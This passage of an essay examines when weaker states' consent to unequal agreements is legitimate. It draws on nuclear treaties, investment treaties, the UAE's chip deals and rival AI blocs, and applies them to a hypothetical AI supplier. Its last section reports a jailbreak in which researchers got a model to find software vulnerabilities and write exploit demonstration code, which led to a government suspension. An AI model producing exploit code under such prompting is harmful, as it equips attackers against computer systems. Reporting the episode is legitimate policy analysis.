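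In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining. No state would be able to veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and refused to give up its veto. In December the commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

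The Baruch Plan might have made almost everyone safer, including Soviet citizens. But the Soviet government had reason to distrust a plan that let the United States keep the bomb during the transition, under an authority that American allies would probably dominate. Even good terms achieve little if the most important parties don't trust the other side to keep them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, was openly unequal. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it. It let five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being, while the other members promised never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, those members received a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that all members would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

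The treaty's results give it a strong claim to legitimacy. Guzman counted 189 members in 2012 and thought it might have greatly reduced the number of nuclear-armed states. A country that gives up nuclear weapons also gains if its neighbours do the same, so even an unequal bargain can serve the weaker side. The treaty is weaker on integrity, because all of its five nuclear powers still have their arsenals more than half a century later.

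India took part in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but refused to sign it. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. China had done so in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. India objected that the treaty gave permanent privileges to states that had tested early and asked far less of them than of everyone else. India exploded a device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998, when Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

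India had a serious objection to facing a nuclear-armed China without the bomb or a reliable ally that had one, as Pakistan did to facing a nuclear-armed India. Scanlon's test does not clearly favour either country, which suggests that it is decisive mainly when one side has much more at stake than the other.

India's refusal to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also affected countries that had signed. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten controls on nuclear trade. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from its usual conditions, although India had not joined the treaty. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons partly to get civilian technology then saw India get the technology and keep its weapons. An AI regime would lose credibility in the same way if it denied chips to small countries that refused its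 rules but made exceptions for large ones.

In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Many developing countries favoured fixed periods, which would have let them press for disarmament at each renewal. The treaty allowed a majority to decide for everyone. Once it was clear that a majority supported an indefinite extension, the conference adopted it without a vote, along with new commitments on disarmament and regular reviews. The reluctant members had accepted majority rule in advance, so the decision had a better basis than an amendment Northgate makes alone. But they gave up much of their leverage, because the nuclear powers never had to seek another renewal.

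In a 2009 nuclear supply agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, either of which can produce material for a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require this commitment. In return, the United States agreed to cooperate on nuclear power and accepted that the Emirates' terms should be no less favourable than those it gave any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If one of those states gets a better deal, the Emirates may ask for talks on amending the agreement to restore equal treatment, but the clause does not guarantee the result.

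The Emirates had already announced that they would forgo enrichment, and they later bought their reactors from South Korea, so they were less dependent than Talvia. Still, Talvia could ask for a similar most-favoured-nation clause. If Northgate then let another government take suspensions to an independent arbitrator, Talvia could demand the same. The clause would protect the weaker side, unlike those in China's unequal treaties, which spread privileges among the strong.

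### Who judges whether the terms are good

Powerful parties generally think their own rules are good. If Northgate may impose any rule that is beneficial, and also decides which rules are beneficial, then requiring a benefit doesn't rule out any rule it thinks is good.

Buchanan and Keohane rely on many outsiders, such as advocacy groups, experts and national legislatures, rather than a single judge. Each can uncover and publicise part of the truth, and an institution that can't predict what they will find has a reason to behave well. This works less well for AI, because outside evaluators often need the developer's permission to study a model closely. Talvia could make that access a term of the contract.

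Raz's account leads to a similar demand. Kirby quotes his statement that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects". Placani uses this condition to criticise the service conception in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. If Northgate justifies a rule by citing tests it keeps secret, Talvia cannot reliably tell whether following the rule would help. Northgate would then lack authority on Raz's account, even if the rule were excellent.

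Disagreement about the size of the danger is harder to resolve. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that states signing an agreement would regard AI as roughly as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. A government that thinks the danger is small will see a halt as a pointless sacrifice. Publishing the evidence may reduce the disagreement, but somebody may have to act before it is resolved. In that case, temporary restrictions with a fixed review date are easier to justify than permanent ones.

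### Whether a company can hold this kind of authority

Northgate answers to its shareholders, and Talvians cannot vote its managers out. Its owners could also sell it to someone with different views about safety. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that the standards an institution must meet to be legitimate depend partly on the communities whose acceptance it needs and partly on wider social norms. A company that makes rules for hospitals and police forces may therefore need the acceptance of people who don't consider themselves its customers. Belfield argues that a joint project between the American government, its allies and companies could be more legitimate than one led by large technology companies, though a US-led project would still exclude Talvia.

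A defender of Northgate can reply that it needs no authority over Talvia's police to refuse to help them. A printer may decline to print a pamphlet without claiming a right to govern its author. This is a good defence of a narrow refusal to support tracking, but it does not justify a duty to hand over records or the suspension of the hospitals' service to put pressure on the police. The more Talvia depends on the service, the more a threat to withdraw it works like a command, so Northgate should at least give the ministry enough time to find another supplier.

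### Separating safety from commercial advantage

Many safety rules would also help the company or country that writes them. In Dennis and colleagues' examples, a ban on developing competing models or a requirement to use only the provider's cloud could stop a country from building its own capabilities. A developer could defend either condition on safety grounds, because competitors might copy a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, and a single cloud may be easier to monitor. But both conditions would also protect the developer's revenue. Governments that impose export controls face the same suspicion of self-interest, since a rule that keeps chips from unsafe users may also keep them from successful rivals.

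A rule can be good even if the motives behind it are mixed. An airline may lobby for strict safety inspections partly to burden its smaller competitors, and the inspections may still save lives. The rule should be judged by whether a narrower one would make people about as safe. Instead of forbidding Talvian companies to train competing models, Northgate could require those models to pass the same safety tests as its own, with an independent body running the tests. If Northgate refused and could not explain what danger the narrower rule would leave, Talvia would have good reason to treat the ban as an ordinary commercial term, binding only if Talvia had validly consented to it.

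## What a weaker party's signature shows: evidence from treaties

The argument for enforcing hard bargains depends on the assumption that a party that signs willingly gains from the deal. If Talvia signed without being forced or deceived, it presumably expected to be better off, so a court that cancelled the contract would only hurt it. The four views of consent start to diverge here, because a government can sign willingly and still end up worse off than before anyone proposed the deal. Treaties provide the best evidence, since states have signed thousands and researchers have studied why. None of that research was about AI, so applying it to Talvia goes beyond what the researchers claimed.

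### Joining a pact you wish did not exist

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber, in *Ruling the World* (2000), argued that some states have "go-it-alone power", meaning they can gain by cooperating among themselves whether or not anyone else takes part. Once they go ahead, countries outside the pact may lose trade, investment or influence. Those countries can no longer choose the old situation and must either join or stay out. They may join willingly and still wish the pact had never started.

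Suppose a country's foreign trade is worth 10 to it before the pact. That value falls to 4 if the pact goes ahead without the country, and to 7 if the country joins. A sensible government joins, even though it ends up 3 worse off than it began. A second country that also starts at 10 signs too if joining would raise the value to 13 and refusing would leave it at 10.

Each government does better by 3 if it signs than if it refuses, so each should be equally keen to sign and could truthfully tell its parliament that refusing would be a mistake. Neither the signature nor the minister's enthusiasm shows which country lost 3 and which gained 3. To find that out, we have to know what each country had before and whether it could have kept that by refusing.

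The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994, was one of the main examples in Gruber's (1999) *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*. Gruber argued that nobody bullied or coerced the Mexican and Canadian governments into joining, yet they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" the arrangement. A trade agreement between the United States and Canada in the late 1980s had given Canadian exporters better access to American customers than their Mexican competitors had. When Mexico sought its own agreement, Canada could join the talks or be left out while Mexico gained similar access.

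The evidence seems better for Canada than for Mexico. Cameron, in *North American Free Trade, Public Goods, and Asymmetrical Bargaining*, attributes Canada's reluctance to its politicians' expectation that a three-way agreement would bring little economic benefit and no more influence. But he thinks Mexico did want the economic benefits. The Wilson Center's *Long NAFTA and Now* also traces the agreement partly to Mexico's efforts to address its national problems. Mexico's government wanted a treaty that would make its market reforms hard to reverse, so it may have been closer to the country that went from 10 to 13.

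The old situation can also be a poor baseline for comparison. A country that had 10 last year might have fallen to 6 without any pact, for instance because its main export was losing value, so joining at 7 would be a small gain. Gruber's argument therefore requires an estimate of what would have happened if the powerful states had not gone ahead, which is much harder to establish than what a country had before.

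Even so, the argument helps explain who has the most influence in negotiations. In *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, Gruber (2004) expected it to be the participants who are least unhappy without an agreement, or who can remove the status quo as an option. That advantage can continue after an agreement is signed. According to Herman (2026), in *Trumps's Free Trade Distaste is More Than a Bargaining Ploy*, the American president said in June 2026 that he was "not looking to renew" NAFTA's successor, and that his country needed nothing from Canada or Mexico.

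Rosecrance's *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?* credits Gruber with new insights into why states join international institutions but disagrees with his explanation of why those institutions have become stronger and more numerous. The numerical example shows that a party can sign willingly after a loss, but not how often this happens.

Someone who thinks that the absence of force and fraud is enough for legitimate consent can accept all of this. The United States did not wrong Mexico by trading with Canada, and a treaty that leaves a country at 7 still binds it. But defenders of this view can no longer support it by inferring from the signature that the weaker side is better off than before.

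Critics who think dependence undermines consent now have an example where nobody had to make a threat. They still have to show that the loss was a wrong. A shopkeeper whose sales fall when a supermarket opens nearby may well have to join the supermarket's delivery scheme, but most people would not say the supermarket had coerced anyone.

On the view that consent counts under certain conditions, the example affects how we judge Talvia's outside option. That option was tolerable at signing because refusing would have left Talvia's position unchanged. Suppose instead that Northgate's home government and its allies had first formed a bloc and bought most of the world's chips, including those Talvia used to buy on the open market. Refusing would then have left Talvia worse off than before, and the bloc would have been responsible.

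People who judge terms by their results would ask instead whether the pact does enough good to justify moving some countries from 10 to 7. The same question applies to the coalition against superintelligence that Scher and colleagues propose.

### The race to sign investment treaties

Bilateral investment treaties provide more detailed evidence of why weaker states sign. In these treaties, two governments promise to protect each other's investors. Most pair a rich country, whose companies invest abroad, with a poorer country that wants the investment. A typical treaty requires the host government to compensate foreign companies if it seizes their property and forbids it to treat them worse than local ones. It also lets a company take the host government to international arbitration without its home government's permission. The investors' home governments, not the companies, wrote the standard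 drafts.

Guzman (1998), in *Why LDCs Sign Treaties That Hurt Them*, tried to explain why less developed countries so readily signed investment treaties with terms they had opposed. In 1938 US Secretary of State Cordell Hull told Mexico that no government may seize private property without "prompt, adequate and effective" payment. After the Second World War, developing countries attacked this rule, and in 1973 the UN General Assembly passed one of the resolutions against it by 108 votes to one. Yet by the mid-1970s West Germany alone had signed more than forty investment treaties, which generally gave investors even more protection than Hull had demanded. By July 1996 there were 1,010 such treaties, and 149 countries had signed at least one.

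Guzman doubted that developing countries had changed their minds, because they were signing the treaties and denouncing Hull's rule in the same years. He also rejected the idea that they only wanted to clarify the law, since a rule can be clear without favouring investors so heavily. The treaties also gave these countries little besides the investor protection they had opposed at the United Nations.

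His own explanation begins with a government that promises low taxes to attract a factory. Once the company has built the factory, it cannot take it away, so the government can raise taxes without driving the company out. Companies foresee this, and some decide not to invest. A treaty backed by arbitration makes the government's promise believable, which gives any country that signs an advantage over similar countries that have not.

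The other countries then sign as well, and the advantage disappears. Because they can all make binding promises, they start outbidding one another with tax breaks and weaker pollution rules. If the countries are close substitutes, Guzman argued, the bidding continues until the winner gains almost nothing from the investment.

Talvia could face the same problem. Suppose Northgate is choosing how much to build in Talvia and how much in a neighbouring country with equally cheap electricity. It would prefer a contract that lets it amend the terms on its own, but it would build in both countries even without one. These invented figures show what Talvia would get. The neighbour's position is the same with the roles reversed.

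| | Neighbour refuses the clause | Neighbour accepts the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Talvia refuses the clause | 10 | 4 |
| Talvia accepts the clause | 14 | 7 |

Whatever the neighbour does, Talvia does better by accepting. It gets 14 instead of 10 if the neighbour refuses, because most of the investment moves to Talvia, and 7 instead of 4 if the neighbour accepts. The neighbour reasons the same way, so both accept and get 7 each, although each would have had 10 if both had refused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talvia ends up with the same loss as the country in Gruber's example, but no powerful bloc went ahead without it. Northgate only had to offer the clause to two countries that could not rely on each other to refuse.

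Guzman's conclusion depends on an assumption that he defended but did not test. He assumed that investors would go elsewhere in the developing world if one country offered them worse terms, but that not too many would return to rich countries if every developing country did so. He found this plausible because developing countries offer cheap labour and natural resources that investors cannot easily find elsewhere. For data centres, the equivalent question is whether developers would still build abroad if every country like Talvia refused the amendment clause. If they would build at home instead, a joint refusal could leave Talvia without a data centre.

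*The BIT Generation's Emergence as a Collective Action Problem* disputes Guzman's account. It points out that countries joined or rejected the system at different times over decades, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma choose once. It also argues that a single system of investment rules becomes more valuable as more countries join. If so, a country that signs may help earlier signatories instead of taking investment from them.

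### Evidence that countries followed their rivals

Elkins, Guzman and Simmons (2006) tested the competition theory statistically in *Competing for Capital*. (This Simmons is the political scientist Beth Simmons, not the philosopher A. John Simmons.) They followed about 6,800 pairs of countries from 1958 until the start of 2000, leaving out pairs of rich countries, and recorded when, if ever, each pair signed its first investment treaty. About 1,130 of them signed one.

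For each country that might receive investment, they calculated how many treaties its competitors already had, giving the closest competitors the most weight. They measured closeness in three ways: whether two countries exported to the same markets, exported the same goods, or had similar education and infrastructure. They also controlled for other possible influences, including the size of each economy and whether the two countries were allies.

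Countries signed sooner when their competitors had more treaties, on all three measures. The link was strongest for countries that exported the same goods, where each additional treaty in the competitors' average went with an 11 percent higher rate of signing, so four more would go with a rate about 50 percent higher. On the other two measures, each additional treaty went with a rate 4 or 5 percent higher. Having competitors with the same religion, language or former coloniser made no clear difference, which suggests that countries were not just imitating others like themselves.

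A further test used the difference between mines and factories. A bauxite mine has to be where the bauxite is, but a company can put a shoe factory almost anywhere, so countries compete harder for factories. If the investors' home governments had driven the treaties, they would probably have cared most about mines, because a mining company cannot move away from a hostile government. Elkins and colleagues instead found that a country whose exports were all fuel, ores and metals signed at a rate about 27 percent lower than one that exported none. A data centre cannot move once built, but many countries can compete for it beforehand, so in that respect it is more like the shoe factory.

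Caribbean countries tried to limit the competition by agreeing guidelines through their regional organisation, CARICOM, under which members would refuse certain investor protections. But between 1987 and 1994 Jamaica, a member, signed treaties with Britain, the United States and several other countries on terms that went against the guidelines.

Some of the results fit the theory less well. Countries that used credit from the International Monetary Fund signed at a rate about 40 percent higher, which might be because lenders had encouraged them or because they had already accepted similar obligations as a condition of their loans. Countries that investors rated highly for law and order signed more often, although the theory implied that they had less need to. Competition also could not easily explain treaties between two poor countries with little money to invest, such as Sudan and Zambia.

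A larger limitation is that the data record what countries did but not what officials were thinking. A minister who had carefully worked out what the country would lose by falling behind would sign soon after its rivals, but so would one who copied them without reading the treaty.

If competition was the main reason these countries signed, better procedures would not have helped them much. Talvia could have a year to study the amendment clause and excellent lawyers to explain it, and still accept it because its neighbour might. The complaint against Northgate is also weaker than if it had made a threat, though Northgate gains from the rivalry and may encourage it. Guzman also thought that investment treaties made the world economy more efficient even if they left developing countries as a group with less, and someone who judges terms by their results would have to weigh that. Such a gain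 does not justify the terms to the losers unless somebody shares it with them.

### Why the treaties had the terms they did

Competition can explain why a country would want a treaty without explaining why it accepted a particular clause. In *Delegating Differences*, Allee and Peinhardt (2010) coded nearly 1,500 investment treaties by whether they let investors take disputes to the World Bank's arbitration centre. Governments that receive investment often dislike such clauses because foreign arbitrators can order them to compensate investors for the effects of their policies. Investors' home governments generally wanted the clauses and usually got them, especially when they had much more bargaining power than the other side.

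*Evaluating Three Explanations for the Design of Bilateral Investment Treaties* (2013), a later article by the same two political scientists, compared explanations for why some treaties are easier to enforce than others. It examined, among other things, whether the two governments had agreed to arbitration in advance. The bargaining power and preferences of the country exporting capital best predicted how enforceable a treaty was. Allee and Peinhardt found no evidence that governments with bad reputations accepted the strongest enforcement clauses, as would be expected if they had wanted to reassure investors.

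These findings seem to conflict with those of Elkins and colleagues, who emphasised the weaker country's own decision to sign. The two sets of findings are compatible if the weaker country mostly chose whether and when to sign, and the stronger one mostly chose the terms. Elkins and colleagues themselves thought developing countries had to accept the core terms as offered or not sign.

Talvia's signature is therefore better evidence that it wanted the data centre than that it wanted the amendment clause. This supports judging each clause separately, as the conditional view recommends. It matters much less to someone who thinks agreement without force or fraud is enough, because that standard doesn't require the weaker side to like the terms.

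But a clause that the stronger side won through bargaining power may still benefit the weaker side. Bauerle Danzman (2016) found that only treaties with strong arbitration clauses were associated with more investment in infrastructure. Infrastructure is expensive and hard to move, so its investors have good reason to want protection. Similarly, Northgate might build a larger data centre if the contract let it audit the site, and Talvia might gain from a clause it would have preferred to leave out.

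Bodea and Ye (2015) note fears about human rights and the environment, but report that the best recent studies found more foreign investment in countries that signed more treaties. These findings are evidence that the treaties were of some use to the countries that signed them. They are also consistent with Guzman, who expected signers to attract investment partly at the expense of their rivals. To test whether developing countries gained as a group, researchers would have to estimate how much investment the group would have received without any treaties.

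### Officials who did not understand the risks

Guzman's theory, like Gruber's, assumes that governments knew roughly what they were agreeing to. The political scientist Lauge Poulsen questioned this in *Bounded Rationality and Economic Diplomacy* (2015). Using statistics, archives and more than a hundred interviews, he found that developing countries' governments usually overestimated the treaties' economic benefits and almost entirely ignored the risks. "Bounded rationality" means that people with limited time and information rely on mental shortcuts, which can cause predictable mistakes.

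Those mistakes could be expensive. According to Elkins and colleagues, arbitrators had ordered the Czech Republic to pay about $350 million and Ecuador about $70 million. An interview with Poulsen published by IISD, a sustainable development research institute, reports almost 700 known cases against 107 states over thirty years.

Poulsen and Aisbett (2013) found in *When the claim hits* that developing countries often ignored the risk of investor claims until they faced one themselves. This is hard to reconcile with careful calculation, because a well-informed government would also have learned from claims against other countries.

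*Bounded Rationality and the Diffusion of Modern Investment Treaties* studies one country in depth, South Africa, which signed many investment treaties after apartheid ended in 1994. In 2007, European investors brought a claim over rules intended to give black South Africans a larger share of the mining industry. The government then reviewed its treaties and acknowledged that officials had not fully appreciated the risks when they signed.

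In terms of the earlier numbers, such a country starts at 10 and would stay there if it refused. Nobody has reduced its options beforehand. It expects 13 from the treaty, so it signs as willingly as the country that does gain 3, but it gets only 8.

This evidence has limits too. Officials who want to escape blame for an unpopular treaty have a reason to say nobody warned them. Interviews years later may also understate what people knew, and one country's experience cannot show how common the mistake was. Still, the finding that governments reacted mainly to claims against themselves does not depend on what officials remember.

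Governments that have learned about a risk may not correct every term that creates it. *Last Year's Model?* finds that experience of arbitration changed the substantive rules countries put in later treaties, but not the provisions on how investors bring disputes. Officials may have been slow to see that procedure mattered, or they may have seen it but could not get the other side to agree.

Ignorance is a problem for the view that consent needs only the absence of force and fraud. On that view these governments are bound, because nobody had deceived them and they could have read the treaties. But the view's defenders usually argue that a government knows its own interests better than outsiders do, and here outsiders who had read the arbitration clause may have known more. The conditional view would treat such consent as defective unless the government was to blame for not knowing. Blame seems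 harsh for a ministry with two overworked lawyers, and fairer for one that ignored its lawyers' advice.

Rich countries also sign agreements they have not thought through, so dependence does not explain this kind of mistake. If we judge terms by what they do, the mistake alone does not make them bad. For example, a ban on designing biological weapons would be just as reasonable if Talvia's minister had never read it.

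### How to tell the reasons apart in an AI agreement

To find out why Talvia accepted the amendment clause, we would first need to know what it expected to happen if it refused. If officials thought that Northgate would build in a neighboring country instead, competition is a likely explanation. A useful test is whether Talvia would have supported a binding agreement among similar countries to reject the clause. It would have had a strong reason to do so if it accepted the clause only because of its rivals, but no reason if it wanted the clause for its own sake.

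The order in which countries signed would also help explain why they did. Suppose Talvia refused the clause for two years, then accepted it shortly after three other countries with spare electricity had done so. That would suggest Talvia was competing with them, although it might also have copied them without much thought. Drafts and minutes could show whether officials had discussed losing the data centre.

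The best evidence about bargaining power would come from comparing Northgate's contracts with different governments. If larger economies got an independent arbitrator and Talvia asked for one but didn't get it, Northgate's leverage probably explains the difference. If every customer has the same amendment clause, the comparison shows less, because Northgate may be powerful enough to impose that clause on everyone or may only be saving the cost of separate contracts.

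Such a comparison has to separate Northgate's own terms from those its home government requires. If Northgate and all its domestic rivals had identical bans on certain foreign nationals in their contracts, that would suggest the bans came from the export licence. They would then be evidence of the home government's power over Talvia rather than Northgate's.

If the files contain no estimate of what a suspension would cost the hospitals, ministers probably approved the contract without weighing the risk. Researchers could also check whether Talvia changed its position after Northgate suspended a ministry in another country. A government that had already considered suspension would have less reason to change its position than one that had not. But even a careful government might learn from the suspension that Northgate was more willing to use its powers than it had seemed, so a change of position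 would not prove that officials had been ignorant of the risk.

More than one explanation may be true. Talvia's energy minister may have feared losing the data centre to a neighbour, and the health minister may never have read the suspension clause. Legal advice would help the health minister, but only an agreement with the neighbour could remove the energy minister's fear. Neither would be enough if Northgate could still refuse to change the clause and take its chips to a third country.

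## How much choice host states and compute-hosting countries have

Talvia is a simple case because it faced one supplier and had little to bargain with besides cheap electricity. Real governments can sometimes pay for their own chips, turn to a rival supplier or hold back minerals that the supplier needs. The United Arab Emirates had far more money than most countries that want data centres, but it still scrapped Chinese equipment, accepted monitoring and promised huge investments in the United States before many chips arrived.

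### What the Emirates accepted, and from whom

G42, the Emirates' state-backed AI company, used to own shares in several Chinese firms and run equipment from China's Huawei in its data centres. But it also wanted American chips, which needed an export licence from the US government. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, by researchers who visited the country in late 2024, reports that G42 responded to American pressure by selling its shares in ByteDance and other Chinese firms in November 2023 and by scrapping Chinese hardware. A G42 representative valued the hardware at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although much of it had already lost value with age.

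G42 told the researchers that it had sold the shares willingly. That is true in the sense that no American official could order an Emirati company to sell. But officials could refuse the licences, and G42's chief executive said publicly that the company could not work with both sides. Weaker parties can also satisfy a condition only on paper. Bloomberg reported that the shares went to another Abu Dhabi fund under the same national security adviser who chairs G42, so G42 may have given up less than it seemed to.

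Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024 came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" that set binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the agreement's drafters consulted both governments closely, and American lawmakers and national security officials contributed directly. G42 accepted these terms as part of a commercial investment, but the US government had helped shape them. Any other American partner would probably have had to ask for something similar.

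The governments themselves made the next agreement, a partnership on AI announced during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Its first project was Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre involving G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The Emirati ambassador, Al Otaiba (2025), said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that the Emirates would also invest in digital infrastructure in the United States. The embassy now puts the country's total commitment to its American partnership at $1.4 trillion.

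Al Otaiba also said that, under the security rules, Emirati organisations that receive restricted American technology accept regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. This gives the Emirates a role in monitoring, which Talvia never had. But the monitoring would cover the Emirati users, and the ambassador mentioned no right for the Emirates to inspect OpenAI.

Even with these agreements, the chips arrived slowly. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department cancelled a planned worldwide system of chip limits just before the visit, but older rules still required the department to approve every sale to the Emirates. In November 2025 it authorised the export of 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. G42 had hoped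 for 100,000 a year. The department reportedly acted only after pressing the Emirates to deliver the promised investments, and it attached security and reporting conditions.

G42 is testing a safeguard it designed itself, a system that tracks every task on its chips and lets American partners see in real time who is using them. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, has called this voluntary. No law seems to have required it, but a company waiting for export licences has an obvious reason to volunteer. Refusing would probably have meant fewer chips or a longer wait, which would have been unpleasant but not ruinous for a country as rich as the UAE. On the conditional view, then, G42's offer can still count as consent.

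On 14 July 2026, the Commerce Department moved the Emirates into the same export category as longstanding NATO allies. G42 can now buy advanced chips without the security conditions that applied to its earlier shipments. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitment in return and no visible concession on relations with China or Russia, although Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned. Just Security suggests that the administration wanted to revive the investments and reward a supporter in the war with Iran.

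Private money may also have played a part. Before the November approvals, the Emirati national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy. Just Security suggests these ties may have helped with the July rule, but doesn't show that they did. If they helped, other countries could learn little from the Emirates' success about what a fair negotiation can achieve.

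The Emirates also kept much of its business with China. Its non-oil trade with China was worth $82 billion in 2023, and a state-owned telecommunications company was still working with Huawei in 2024. One senior official told the CSIS researchers that the country had to separate from China only in "that isolated part of our economy". The Emirates limited what it gave up and later got the United States to drop conditions it had imposed, while Talvia managed to do neither.

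This is good evidence that the Emirates had a real chance to change the terms, but weaker evidence that it is now secure. The Commerce Department made the July rule by itself and could reverse it the same way, and Just Security warns that the decision may not survive a change of leadership in Washington. On Pettit's account, the Emirates has gained better treatment from a more powerful state but no control over how that state will treat it in the future.

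### Two blocs and a letter

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the State Department wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance that suppliers could use to apply pressure, and said it did not intend to isolate any country. The United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. Members get access to shared investment projects, and Washington encourages them to coordinate their export controls.

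At a summit in June, 35 governments signed a looser text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the signatories committed to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI. Unlike Northgate's usage policy, the statement was agreed between governments and concerns the laws a country passes. But developers would benefit from light regulation, and although the statement is not binding, a signatory might find it awkward to impose strict rules on an American company later.

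China then founded a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine governments, including Russia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July. By late November, The Standard counted 37 members of WAICO and 26 signatories of Pax Silica.

Kazakhstan joined both the American and Chinese initiatives. Its AI minister signed the American declaration in Washington on 25 June and attended the signing in Shanghai three weeks later. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (2026) explains that Kazakhstan needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. It also had commercial reasons to keep both relationships. The Korea Times's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan has a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia,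 to build a "data center valley", and that local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement (*US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, carried by the Indian Express). The drafters wrote that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They did not name China, but Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groups.

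No public evidence shows that the State Department sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when officials planned to send it or whether they would change it first. Al Manassa reported in August that it had not gone out. Kazakhstan was still in both groups in October, according to RUSI, and in late November, according to The Standard.

Whether such a letter would be a threat depends on the baseline. If the United States had set this condition before Kazakhstan signed, it would have been part of the offer. But by August Kazakhstan was already a member of a group that its founders said was not meant to isolate anybody. The United States would be changing the terms after Kazakhstan had accepted them, much as Northgate did when it amended its usage policy. American officials could reply that a non-binding declaration gave Kazakhstan no right to stay. Even so, a government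 that left WAICO to keep its place might, like the countries Gruber describes, sign willingly but wish that nobody had made it choose.

Central Asian governments did not hurry to comply. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that, four days after the story broke, Kazakhstan's academy of sciences agreed to build a scientific AI platform with its Chinese counterpart. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to the president of Uzbekistan, said his country wanted both America's advanced chips and models and China's much cheaper ones. Uzbekistan belongs only to WAICO. These responses suggest both governments thought they had some room to refuse, but this was only a mild test of their freedom to do so because nobody had yet lost anything by refusing.

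Ten Pax Silica members went further on 15 November and signed the San Francisco Declaration. The United States signed with Britain, India, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel and two Gulf states, Qatar and the Emirates. Kazakhstan did not sign. The declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces in full, defines the technologies and infrastructure that the ten want to protect and commits them to setting up working groups. The signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the declaration does not commit the United States to keep supplying chips or models.

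The declaration's wording is a clue that the United States led the drafting. An American executive order had renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. The declaration uses the American name throughout, with a footnote explaining that for some participants it means artificial intelligence. The partners may well have influenced more important parts of the text.

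They continued to deal with China after signing. The Standard reports that within days Australia had agreed to hold talks with Beijing on AI safety and governance, and that Singapore's prime minister was promoting cooperation with China in healthcare and manufacturing. So far, Pax Silica has left its members more freedom than the draft letter would have.

### The models that went dark

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to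 Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply by disabling both models for all customers, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

The National Law Review (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order from the start but obeyed it.

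Americans and foreigners lost access on the same day, but they did not all regain it at the same time. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for the other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. The next day, it announced that it had restored both models. Anthropic did not name the foreign partners, so it is hard to tell from its account how long each waited.

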